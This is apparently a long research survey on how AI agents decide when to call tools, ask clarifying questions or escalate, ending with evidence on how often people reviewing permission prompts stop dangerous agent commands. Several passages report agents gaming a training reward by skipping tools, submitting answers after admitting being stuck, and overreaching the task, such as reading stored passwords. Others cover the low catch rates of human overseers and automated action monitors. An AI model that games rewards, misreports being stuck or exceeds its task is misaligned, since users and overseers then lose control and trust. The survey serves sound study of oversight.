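Models released in the second half of 2026 still differ widely in how many of their tool calls are useful. In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models the same 27 tools and 191 tasks, such as checking an expense claim against a receipt and a policy document. People had first solved each task and listed the facts that mattered. A call counted as effective if it was the first to find one of those facts or helped a later call do so.

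In one example, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved the same task, but two of GPT-6.1 Sol's three steps found new evidence, compared with two of DeepSeek's 15. More generally, the stronger models in a company's range usually made fewer calls and did less unproductive work. However, under this measure an agent gets no credit for confirming a fact it has already found, even when a second check is worthwhile.

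In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) tested a tool call with zero value. DeepSeek's Flash model had to open a door in a simulation and could inspect a key first. Its instructions included an up-to-date list of which keys worked and a note that inspecting a key would only repeat the list. The model inspected a key in 14 of 48 sessions, and each time it then opened the door with that key.

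Yin then added a short exchange before the task, in which the user said that penguins are birds and the assistant acknowledged it. With this addition, the model inspected no keys in 48 sessions. In a follow-up with two working keys, it inspected a key in nine of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first and in one of 12 when it was listed second. Neither the added exchange nor the tool order affects the value of an inspection, so an agent weighing value against cost would have ignored both.

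When Yin asked the model why it had inspected a key, its explanations cited caution and never mentioned the order of the tools. A model's explanation can therefore be unreliable evidence of why it made a call. The study covers one model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, in a very simple task.

### Why models call too often

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* traces unnecessary calls to two causes. Its tests gave models mathematics problems and a tool that runs Python code. On school-level problems that they could usually solve without the tool, models averaged 0.93 calls per problem, nearly as many as on harder ones.

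The tool also seemed to make results worse on the easy problems, where average accuracy fell by 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the group of models. Some of that drop may be an artefact of how the researchers chose the easy problems. They classed a problem as easy for a model if it got at least half of eight attempts right. A few of those successes would have been lucky, so accuracy on such problems tends to fall in any second test. GPT-5.2, for instance, lost 4 points although it called the tool only once in every ten problems.

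The first cause is that models misjudge which problems they can solve without the tool. The researchers measured how reliably models could solve each problem alone by having them attempt it 1,024 times. Models did not call the tool less when they could solve a problem more reliably. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it got right more than 90% of the time. On problems it almost never solved alone, it often made no call, apparently because it was confident in its wrong answer.

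To remedy this, the researchers trained models on pairs of solutions to the same problem, teaching them to prefer the solution with fewer tool calls. Calls fell by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, which had already been trained to use tools, but by only 22.7% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose by about 3% for ReTool-32B and about 1% for Qwen3-8B.

The second cause is training that rewards only correct answers. If training doesn't penalize calls, a model should make any call that improves its chance of being right, however slightly. One 7-billion-parameter model's average number of calls per competition problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during such training.

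Training then continued with a penalty for each call in a correct solution, equal to a twentieth of the reward for a right answer. Calls fell by 66.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy fell by about one point for the smaller model and rose by less than one point for the larger. On one set of hard competition problems, however, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 40% to 36%, which suggests that the penalty may have eliminated some useful calls.

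These remedies may work differently for other tools. A model can often work out the result of a Python program without running it, but it has to look up a customer's order history.

### When penalties go too far

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning When Not to Act* that a strong penalty early in training may also teach a model to stop using tools it needs. A model that is still bad at using a tool gains little from it, so it may stop calling the tool before it learns when the tool helps. The researchers did not test this directly, but they found that a moderate penalty improved results and a very large one lowered accuracy.

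Their solution is to make the penalty depend on how hard the question is. During training, the model attempts each question 16 times, at least twice without tools. If d is the share of attempts that fail, a correct attempt that uses c calls keeps this share of its reward:

d + (1 − d) · e^(−(c − m))

Here m is the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt. Suppose an attempt makes m + 1 calls. If all 16 attempts succeed, d is 0 and the attempt keeps only 37% of its reward. If just two succeed, d is 0.875 and it keeps 92%. The penalty therefore strongly discourages extra calls on easy questions but leaves room for experimenting on hard ones.

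Chen and colleagues tried this on three small models. The models scored 7% to 10% higher on average than with a standard training method and made 18% to 25% fewer calls. The penalty accounts for only part of the improvement, because the new method also changed how the models learned from individual words. When the researchers removed only the penalty, one model's calls on a set of multi-step factual questions rose from 2.0 to 3.5, and its score fell from 54.1 to 51.2.

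*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses a simpler allowance, penalizing a model only when it makes more than 1.5 times as many calls as a reference solution. If the reference solution makes four calls, the model can make six without penalty. Removing this penalty lowered results by about 9 points over three benchmarks. The rest of the reward gave credit for matching steps in the reference solution, which on its own encourages a model to make as many calls as possible.

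Models can stop using tools during training even when calls carry no penalty. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a model that answered questions about images cut its tool use from about 20% of the time to about 2% within 80 training steps. Its accuracy rose steadily meanwhile, so the tool may not have been worth using. In *ParaVT* (2026), a model that worked with video dropped from 2.5 calls per attempt to none in seven steps. The researchers saw this as gaming the reward and had to penalize the model for skipping its tools.

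So the number of calls is a poor test of whether training has worked. Some researchers instead reward the model for making the right calls. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), rewarding only the calls needed to reach the answer cut the share of redundant calls from 13.5% to 1.0%. Choosing the wrong tool remained the most common mistake.

Rewards of this kind may also stop a model from learning to call tools in response to irrelevant cues. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned to call a tool whenever a superficial cue appeared in the prompt, because the cue had usually accompanied tasks that needed the tool. This behaviour largely disappeared when the cue and the tool coincided less than about 80% of the time. A reward for calling the tool only when necessary also removed it, without making the agents worse at their tasks. Another language model classified which calls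 were necessary, so any errors it made would affect the training.

### Reading need from a model's hidden states

A model may have better information about its limits than its behaviour suggests. As it reads a prompt, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which it uses to generate its response. Researchers can train a small separate program, called a probe, to make predictions from these numbers before the model writes anything.

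*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a test of whether models call tools when doing so is worthwhile. Its tasks involve calculating, recalling facts or following a procedure, and range from easy to nearly impossible without a tool. A model might have to name the capital of France, for example, or look up a fact about an invented place that no training data could contain.

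Without special instructions, the six models tested called tools freely. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced calls on all tasks, including those that needed them. One small model's accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call per task it cut.

Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped somewhat on easy tasks, but it made some models much less accurate. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then didn't.

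The probe did much better. Sun and colleagues trained it on 900 tasks, labeling a task as needing a tool if the model had failed it without one. On new tasks, the probe was right 85% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. When it scored one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, it gave the first a higher score in 89% to 96% of pairs (a measure called AUROC), compared with 50% for guessing.

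They used the prediction to write the first sentence of the model's reply, stating either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. The model then wrote the rest. This cut calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Most of the reduction in calls came from easier tasks, with 0.66 fewer calls per easy task and 0.24 fewer per hard one. On a separate test of agents that search for information, the method removed up to 56% of searches without lowering accuracy.

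These results suggest that the models had the information they needed but did not use it. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that, in seven models, the decision to call a tool passes through a single compact pattern of internal activity that is much the same for different prompts. The researchers could control whether a model made a call by changing this pattern.

Wu and colleagues also trained probes to predict need, but with less success. On their 500 names, the AUROC ranged from 55% to 80% across six open models. Wu and colleagues took their questions from real conversations, whereas Sun and colleagues designed tasks with a clear boundary between needing a tool and not needing one.

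Even so, the probes often chose better than the models did. When the models could search on at most 40% of the names, using the probe to select those names raised Gemma's score from 0.67 to 0.71 and Qwen3-30B-Instruct's from 0.74 to 0.78.

A probe requires access to the model's hidden states, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide for their main models. A gate like *ToolGate*'s needs only the text of the run, so it would also work with a closed model.

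### Why benefit is harder to predict than need

Whether a model needs a tool depends only on the model and the question. The benefit of calling the tool also depends on what it will return and how well the model will use the result. A hidden state that reflects how well the model knows a subject contains little information about what a search engine will find.

Wu and colleagues trained a second set of probes to predict whether a call would improve the score. On the 500 names, the probes' AUROC ranged from 56% to 69%. Giving them a description of the tool made no consistent difference, probably because a description covers what a tool is for but not how well it will do on a particular question.

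Deciding by need alone can lower a model's score when the tool is poor. In another test, GPT-OSS-120B answered 500 real user questions, such as how Walmart matches its employees' retirement savings. It scored 0.53 without searching and 0.45 when it had to search. When it could choose, it searched on 38% of the questions and scored 0.57. The need probe made it search on 68% of them, and its score fell to 0.50. The probe may have correctly identified many questions where the model needed help, but the search often didn't provide it.

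The blender case has the same structure. The agent's need was the $60 it expected to lose by acting now, regardless of which source it could consult. Consulting the order record would reduce that expected loss by $47, but consulting a record no more accurate than a coin toss would not reduce it at all.

Estimating whether an agent needs help is therefore more useful for deciding to skip a tool call than for deciding to make one. If the agent can reliably tell that it doesn't need help, it can skip the call regardless of the tool. If it does need help, it should also know how often the tool has improved its answers to similar questions. A developer can measure this by running a sample of past questions with and without the tool.

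## Do language models ask and escalate at the right moments?

To estimate the value of a clarifying question, an agent has to predict what the user might reply. Search results are already hard to predict, and a user's reply is harder because the user may misunderstand the question or leave something out. Dong and colleagues have the language model simulate the user's replies before it decides whether to ask.

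### Simulating the answers

Their system starts from a list of things the user might want and a list of actions it could take. It then works as follows:

1. The model gives each possible intention a probability.
2. It writes a few candidate questions, each with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts how a user with each intention would answer. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the chance of each answer.
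4. For each answer, the model states new probabilities as if the user had really given it, and the system finds the best action for them.
5. The system works out each question's value of information from these best actions and subtracts the cost of asking.
6. If the best question has a positive net value, the system asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose a traveller wants either the cheapest flight (60% likely) or the fastest one (40%), and the right booking is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0. Booking the cheapest flight now is worth 6 points on average. The agent could first ask whether she needs to arrive early. The model predicts that 90% of travellers who want speed would say yes, as would 20% of those who want a low price. If the agent books the fastest flight after a yes and the cheapest after a no, it will be right 84% of the time, for an average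 of 8.4 points. The question is worth the extra 2.4 points, so the agent should ask it if asking loses fewer points than that.

### Results in four domains

Dong and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. It had to guess which of 100 animals someone had in mind, for a reward of 1, and diagnose one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. It also had to use a traveller's earlier choices to predict which of three flights she would prefer, and shop online for someone whose request left out details such as size or colour.

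They compared it with four simpler methods: asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it was unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tried several values for the fixed number of questions and the confidence threshold, and used the best for each task and cost. Their system needed no tuning of this kind, and they report that it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

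In the flight task, with GPT-4.1 and a small penalty per question, the system asked an average of 1.5 questions and earned an average reward of 0.36. Asking everyone four questions earned the same reward.

The largest reported gain, 1.36 points, came from the two guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value-of-information system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
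| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The system did worse than the best alternative at the two highest costs. At a cost of 0.20, it lost points by asking questions when it should have asked none. The size of its gain at 0.05 is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives scores of 4.05 out of 20 for the system and 3.79 for the best alternative with the same model, games and cost.

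### Where the estimates go wrong

The system looks only one question ahead, so it should have been very bad at guessing animals. Suppose 100 animals are equally likely, a correct guess earns a reward of 1, and each question subtracts 0.05. One yes-or-no question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, which is worth only 0.01, so the system would guess without asking anything. Yet seven good questions would identify the animal and earn the reward of 1, for a total penalty of 0.35.

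The system asked many questions, apparently because it overestimated their value. In an example game with this penalty per question, it valued an opening question at 0.26. Bayes' rule wouldn't allow a value that high if the animals were about equally likely, but the system instead asks the model for new probabilities after each simulated answer, and the model can become far more confident than the answer justifies. This error seems to have made up for the short lookahead when the penalty was small, and it would also explain the losses when the penalty was large.

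The probabilities come from the model's own statements. Dong and colleagues found them reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diseases, where a mistake matters more. The experimenters also set the same penalty for every question, though a real user may find one question trivial and another intrusive. Limiting questions to a fixed set of answers keeps the calculation manageable but excludes open-ended ones such as "What is the trip for?"

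The newer system that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built allows open answers and applies a penalty based on the length of each question and reply, but it still looks only one step ahead. In one test, it planned cooking tasks for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly as many as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. When given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59%, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask.

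A useful question can look worthless in training if the simulated user answers it badly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model to ask by rewarding questions whose simulated answers prove useful. With GPT-4o as the simulated user, the trained model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests. With a much smaller model in that role, it asked on only 46%. In a check of eight cases, the smaller model's answer matched what the user was supposed to want in only one.

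A capable simulator can err in the other direction by being too helpful. When replying to a wrong plan, an ordinary simulated user left out the fact needed to correct it only 7% of the time, compared with 43% for the people in Tang and colleagues' study. An agent that expects such complete replies will overestimate what it can learn from a person.

### Which facts are worth asking about?

Tang and colleagues' test, Ask2Decide, measures whether agents ask about the right things. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses, with 235 facts that only a simulated operator knows. For most of these facts, a program called a solver can calculate exactly how much each one matters, because every task is an optimization problem.

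The solver gives each plan a loss. The best possible plan has a loss of 0, a plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1, and other plans lose according to how far they fall short of the best. The value of a hidden fact h is then:

min over plans x of max { loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true }

An agent that doesn't know the fact picks the plan whose worst case is least bad, and the value of the fact is the loss that remains in that worst case. The value of information used so far instead weights the cases by their probability. Both measures are zero if the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true.

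For example, one task is to find the most profitable blend of ingredients for a sweet. Using the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so asking about that price has no value. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, so it is worth asking about.

A fact's value also depends on what else the agent knows. In the task with two vehicles, vehicle 1's earlier deadline is worth 0.353 to an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 to one that knows every other hidden fact. A 25-minute limit on rides is worth nothing to the first agent and 0.141 to the second.

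Many of the facts that matter have a decoy, a similar fact about another object that doesn't change the best plan. Vehicle 2's new return time is a decoy, for example. An agent that thinks about its plan should ask about decoys less often than about the facts that matter.

Tang and colleagues tested four models. The models could ask questions until the operator had sent 15 messages, and they were told that their first plan would count. The researchers also tested each model with all the facts given at the start, to see how well it could plan when nothing was missing.

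| Model | Questions per task | Useful facts learned | Decoys learned | First plan impossible | Loss of first plan | Loss when told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

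GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, but when it had to ask for them, it missed about half of the useful ones. Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On 17 larger tasks, it asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the decoys, so it was no more likely to learn a useful fact than a decoy.

All four models improved after the operator rejected their plans. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything but still cut its loss from 0.98 to 0.62, because an agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong and often what is wrong. A test that scores only the final result would therefore miss most of the difference in how well the models asked questions.

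The operator answers only questions about a specific object and gives no useful reply to "Are there any other constraints?" A real dispatcher might well answer that, so the test is probably harder than some real conversations. Agents also face no penalty for asking questions apart from the limit on messages. The test measures whether agents choose the right questions, but it provides little evidence about whether they stop asking at the right time.

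### Gaps that agents don't notice

Agents that write software have a similar problem. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent could get each fact by asking a simulated colleague a specific question. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the facts, but only 39% when it had to ask for them. The other three models did worse, and no model solved more than 10% of the programming tasks.

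These drops look larger than the underlying failure because missing one fact is enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the missing facts in the database tasks. At that rate, an agent that needs four independent facts would find them all in 14% of single attempts. Given three attempts, it would find them all at least once 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's actual success rate.

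Most of the gaps in the information became visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the request and ask questions but couldn't look at the database, it found 11% of the missing facts. An agent that has to ask all its questions at the start will therefore miss much of what it needs to know.

The models also failed in different ways. OpenAI's models rarely noticed that anything was missing, so they carried on with a wrong assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

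Agents seem most likely to miss a gap in their instructions when it doesn't stop them from working. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks in which the goal, background or rules were unclear or missing. Agents completed far fewer tasks without a clear goal. They completed almost as many without clear rules as with them, but the share of runs that followed the intended rules fell by 73 percentage points.

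Huang and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if every request for clarification had received a complete answer. Agents would have finished more of their work but would still have broken most of the rules they had broken before. They tended to ask when they couldn't continue, and not knowing a rule didn't stop them from continuing. How often they asked depended more on the harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, than on the model, so a developer who measures how often a model asks in one harness can't assume it will ask as often in another.

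Newer models still ask few useful questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked for clarification in more than 5% of cases when the task was to find information. Of the 609 questions asked across all models and tasks, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, and 53% concerned one the user had already stated.

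More reasoning doesn't necessarily lead a model to ask more questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above the low setting, it asked very few questions. The model apparently used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to the request as it had first interpreted it.

### At what probability do models escalate?

Deciding whether to escalate is simpler than deciding whether to ask a question, because the agent doesn't have to work out what to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, including whether guests cancelled hotel bookings, lenders approved loans or readers found comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

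The model first made a prediction, then decided whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. To separate this decision from the model's estimate of its own accuracy, the prompt usually stated how accurate a simple rule was for that kind of case. For example, it might include the fact that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their escalation rates differed widely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half of its cases, which they call its implicit threshold.

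| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

The prompts in this test didn't mention costs, so most of these thresholds could be right for some business. By the rule for escalation, a threshold of 53% is right if an error costs about twice as much as a review, and 92% is right if it costs 12 or 13 times as much. A threshold above 100% is never right, because it means the model would send most cases to a person even if it were certain to be correct. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold, as the two GPT-5 models show, so replacing a model with a larger one from the same company could greatly change how many cases reach a person.

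The researchers then removed the stated accuracy and measured how often each model escalated. If a model escalated as often as it had when told it was 90% accurate, they took 90% as its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%.

This measure is indirect, since having less information in the prompt might also affect how often a model escalates in other ways. The errors were large, though. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments. Overconfident models also didn't always have low thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, at 97%, and one of the two highest thresholds.

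### Stating costs, reasoning and fine-tuning

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to correct two of the models by telling them that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating. With that ratio, a model should escalate when the stated accuracy is below 75%. They also let the models reason at greater length before answering. The table gives the share of decisions that were right by this rule:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
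|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The second row shows a failure to weigh costs. Qwen3.5-9B's prompt included the accuracy and the cost ratio, but the model barely changed its decisions until it could also reason. The first and third rows don't show this failure, because their prompts didn't include any costs.

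Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the chance of an error by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right decision almost every time, including on the films, which it had not seen in training, and at cost ratios from 2 to 50.

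The model could do this only because the prompt supplied the accuracy. When the prompt left it out, the share of right decisions fell to about 84% on the two types of case tested. The model still followed the steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% overstates the model's ability, because when the cost ratio is extreme, a model can often make the right decision using an invented accuracy figure. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the model should escalate whenever its accuracy is below 98%, so it should escalate at either 70% or 85%. If an error costs only four times as much, the threshold is 75%, and those two figures lead to different decisions. At that ratio, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

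### Saying and doing

In these experiments a model chose between two options in text, and it may behave differently when it has tools and a task to finish. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared the two situations using everyday requests, such as cleaning up a folder. Ten models first judged whether an agent should take a proposed action or check with the user, then carried out the same tasks with simulated tools.

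Every model paused to ask less often when it was acting than when it was answering in text, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of the difference may arise because the acting version didn't show the proposed action, so a model could choose a safer one. But even in text, rewording the same choice changed how often one model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. An implicit threshold that a developer measures with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves when it acts.

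Clear instructions make models more consistent. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy that settled each case, they followed it 97% to 100% of the time. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents carrying out actions checked with the user in 78% of cases when she had asked to review first, and in 16% when she had told them to go ahead.

### Estimating the probability or weighing the costs?

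An agent can escalate at the wrong moment because it misjudges its chance of being right or badly weighs that chance against what it stands to gain or lose. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 to separate these two causes. In one test, a wrong answer lost a point and a right one gained nothing, so the models should always have declined to answer. On hard science questions, they declined only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers offered them the same odds as a gamble, with no question to answer, they declined 93% to 99% of the time.

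So the models could weigh penalties, but mostly failed to do so while they were also answering a question. Using separate prompts for the answer, the confidence and the decision helped when the penalty for errors was high. On the science questions, where a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, the average score rose from −3.5 to −1.3, still below the 0 that the models would have scored by declining every question.

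In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in newer models. They asked the models very hard questions and raised the penalty for a wrong answer from a tenth of the reward for a right one to 100 times that reward. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models kept answering almost everything, and telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made little difference.

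The researchers then used a formula to decide whether each model should answer, based on its stated confidence and the penalty. At high penalties, this removed between 40% and 99% of the loss, depending on the model. The models were usually wrong on these questions, so almost any rule that made them answer less would have helped, and the improvement is weak evidence that their confidence was informative. All ten models still scored below 0, the score for declining every question. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, was 89% confident on average, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 points.

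A model's stated confidence may depend more on whether it chose to answer than on whether its answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Gemma 3's confidence on short factual questions differed greatly between those it answered and those it declined, but barely differed between right and wrong answers.

Models left to decide for themselves therefore often go wrong first by leaving out the costs, even when they have a usable probability. This is easier to fix than a bad probability estimate. A line of code can compare a probability with a threshold, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuned model learned to do it almost perfectly. Most of the remaining errors then come from the probability estimate, which neither better arithmetic nor a clearer statement of the costs will correct.

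An agent can misjudge the value of a clarifying question by failing to consider a possibility at all. If it doesn't suspect that vehicle 1 has a new deadline, it will calculate that asking about the deadline is worth nothing.

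## How much is a human approval worth when people are asked constantly?

A developer who doesn't trust a model to decide when to escalate can make the agent ask for permission before every risky action. But if the person approves every request, asking is worth nothing, just as a look-up is worth nothing if it can't change the agent's decision.

### What a permission prompt buys

The value of a prompt depends on the reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions that she stops. Suppose a share q of prompts concern harmful actions, each of which would cost H, and the catch rate is k. A prompt is worth sending if:

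q × k × H > c

Here c is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the average cost of any safe actions she blocks by mistake. A developer who assumes that people read every prompt carefully in effect sets k close to 1.

### How many dangerous commands do people stop?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They may still be reading the prompts, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. The same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they do read some requests, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger.

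An experiment gives stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. An automated check, in which a separate model judges each action before it runs, stopped 937 (89%) of the same commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved and missed six that testers had rejected.

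Testers stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as they answered more prompts, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed the same.

These testers had no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful at work. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If those who had answered 50 prompts by then were the fastest clickers, part of the decline reflects who they were rather than how tired they had become. Anthropic was also testing its own product, in an article announcing that the automated check would become Claude Code's default for most individual and team subscribers. However, the check's score is in line with an earlier result in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in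 which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

Records of real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both figures also exclude sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

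### Why people do better in other tests

In two other tests, people stopped most of the bad actions. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or reject an agent's commands under time pressure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass.

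| Test | Share of prompts that were bad | Share of bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Wauters's game | About 34% | About 66% |
| Yan's simulated day, approving every action | 39% | 59.6% |

The game's players knew they were looking for threats, and about one command in three was a threat. Both facts matter, because people tend to miss things that are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for targets in images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

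People looking for a rare target can still recognize it, but they need more evidence before they will report it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but rarity had no consistent effect on how well they could tell targets from other things. The reluctance was greater when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. A user who sees one approved command after another run without trouble gets similar feedback.

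This reluctance is partly reasonable. Suppose 90% of dangerous commands and 5% of safe ones look suspicious to a reviewer. If a third of all commands are dangerous, as in the game, a suspicious one is 90% likely to be dangerous, but if only one in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance falls to 1.8%. The reviewer should still reject a suspicious command if approving a dangerous one is more than about 55 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, but almost all the commands she rejects will be safe.

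Some threats are also hard to recognize. The game's players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of commands that went beyond the task, such as by reading stored passwords. They most often missed "npm run analyze", which looks routine and which 65% approved. The log just above the prompt showed that the script it runs sent data to an outside server. Players also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files. Only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

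Approval prompts often show too little for users to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For instance, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" authorizes whatever that script contains. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, the user had let the agent act without asking.

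### What each catch costs

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous command, and each takes ten seconds to answer. (Yan's participants took about eight.) The number of prompts per catch is 1,000 divided by the catch rate:

| Catch rate | Prompts per dangerous command stopped | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 66%, as in the game | 1,500 | 4 hours |
| 17%, as early in a session | 5,900 | 16 hours |
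| 13.6%, the testers' average | 7,350 | 20 hours |
| 5%, as after 50 prompts | 20,000 | 56 hours |

If the reviewer's time is worth $60 an hour, stopping one dangerous command costs about $1,200 at the average rate and $3,300 late in a session. At those costs, prompts are worth sending for commands that could wipe a company's customer database, but not for commands that could at worst destroy an hour's work. If only one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, these costs are ten times as high.

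### Each prompt lowers the value of the others

These figures are based on a fixed catch rate, but the testers' rate fell as they answered more prompts. An extra prompt therefore also lowers the catch rate on later prompts, an effect that a rule for single cases leaves out.

Suppose a session already has 50 prompts, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous command does $20,000 of damage. A developer adds one more prompt at the start, with a one-in-10,000 chance of being dangerous. Taken alone, the new prompt seems worthwhile because, at a 17% catch rate, it prevents 34 cents of damage on average, while ten seconds of the reviewer's time costs 17 cents.

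But the new prompt moves each of the original 50 back one place. It takes the first place, where the catch rate is 17%, and the last of the original prompts moves to a place where the rate is 5%. The catch rates of the original 50 therefore add up to 12 percentage points less than before, which costs $2.40 on average, seven times what the new prompt saves. Even if answering took no time, the new prompt would do more harm than good unless it was at least 70% as likely to be dangerous as the ones after it. The exact figures assume that the testers' catch rate fell only because of the prompts they had already answered.

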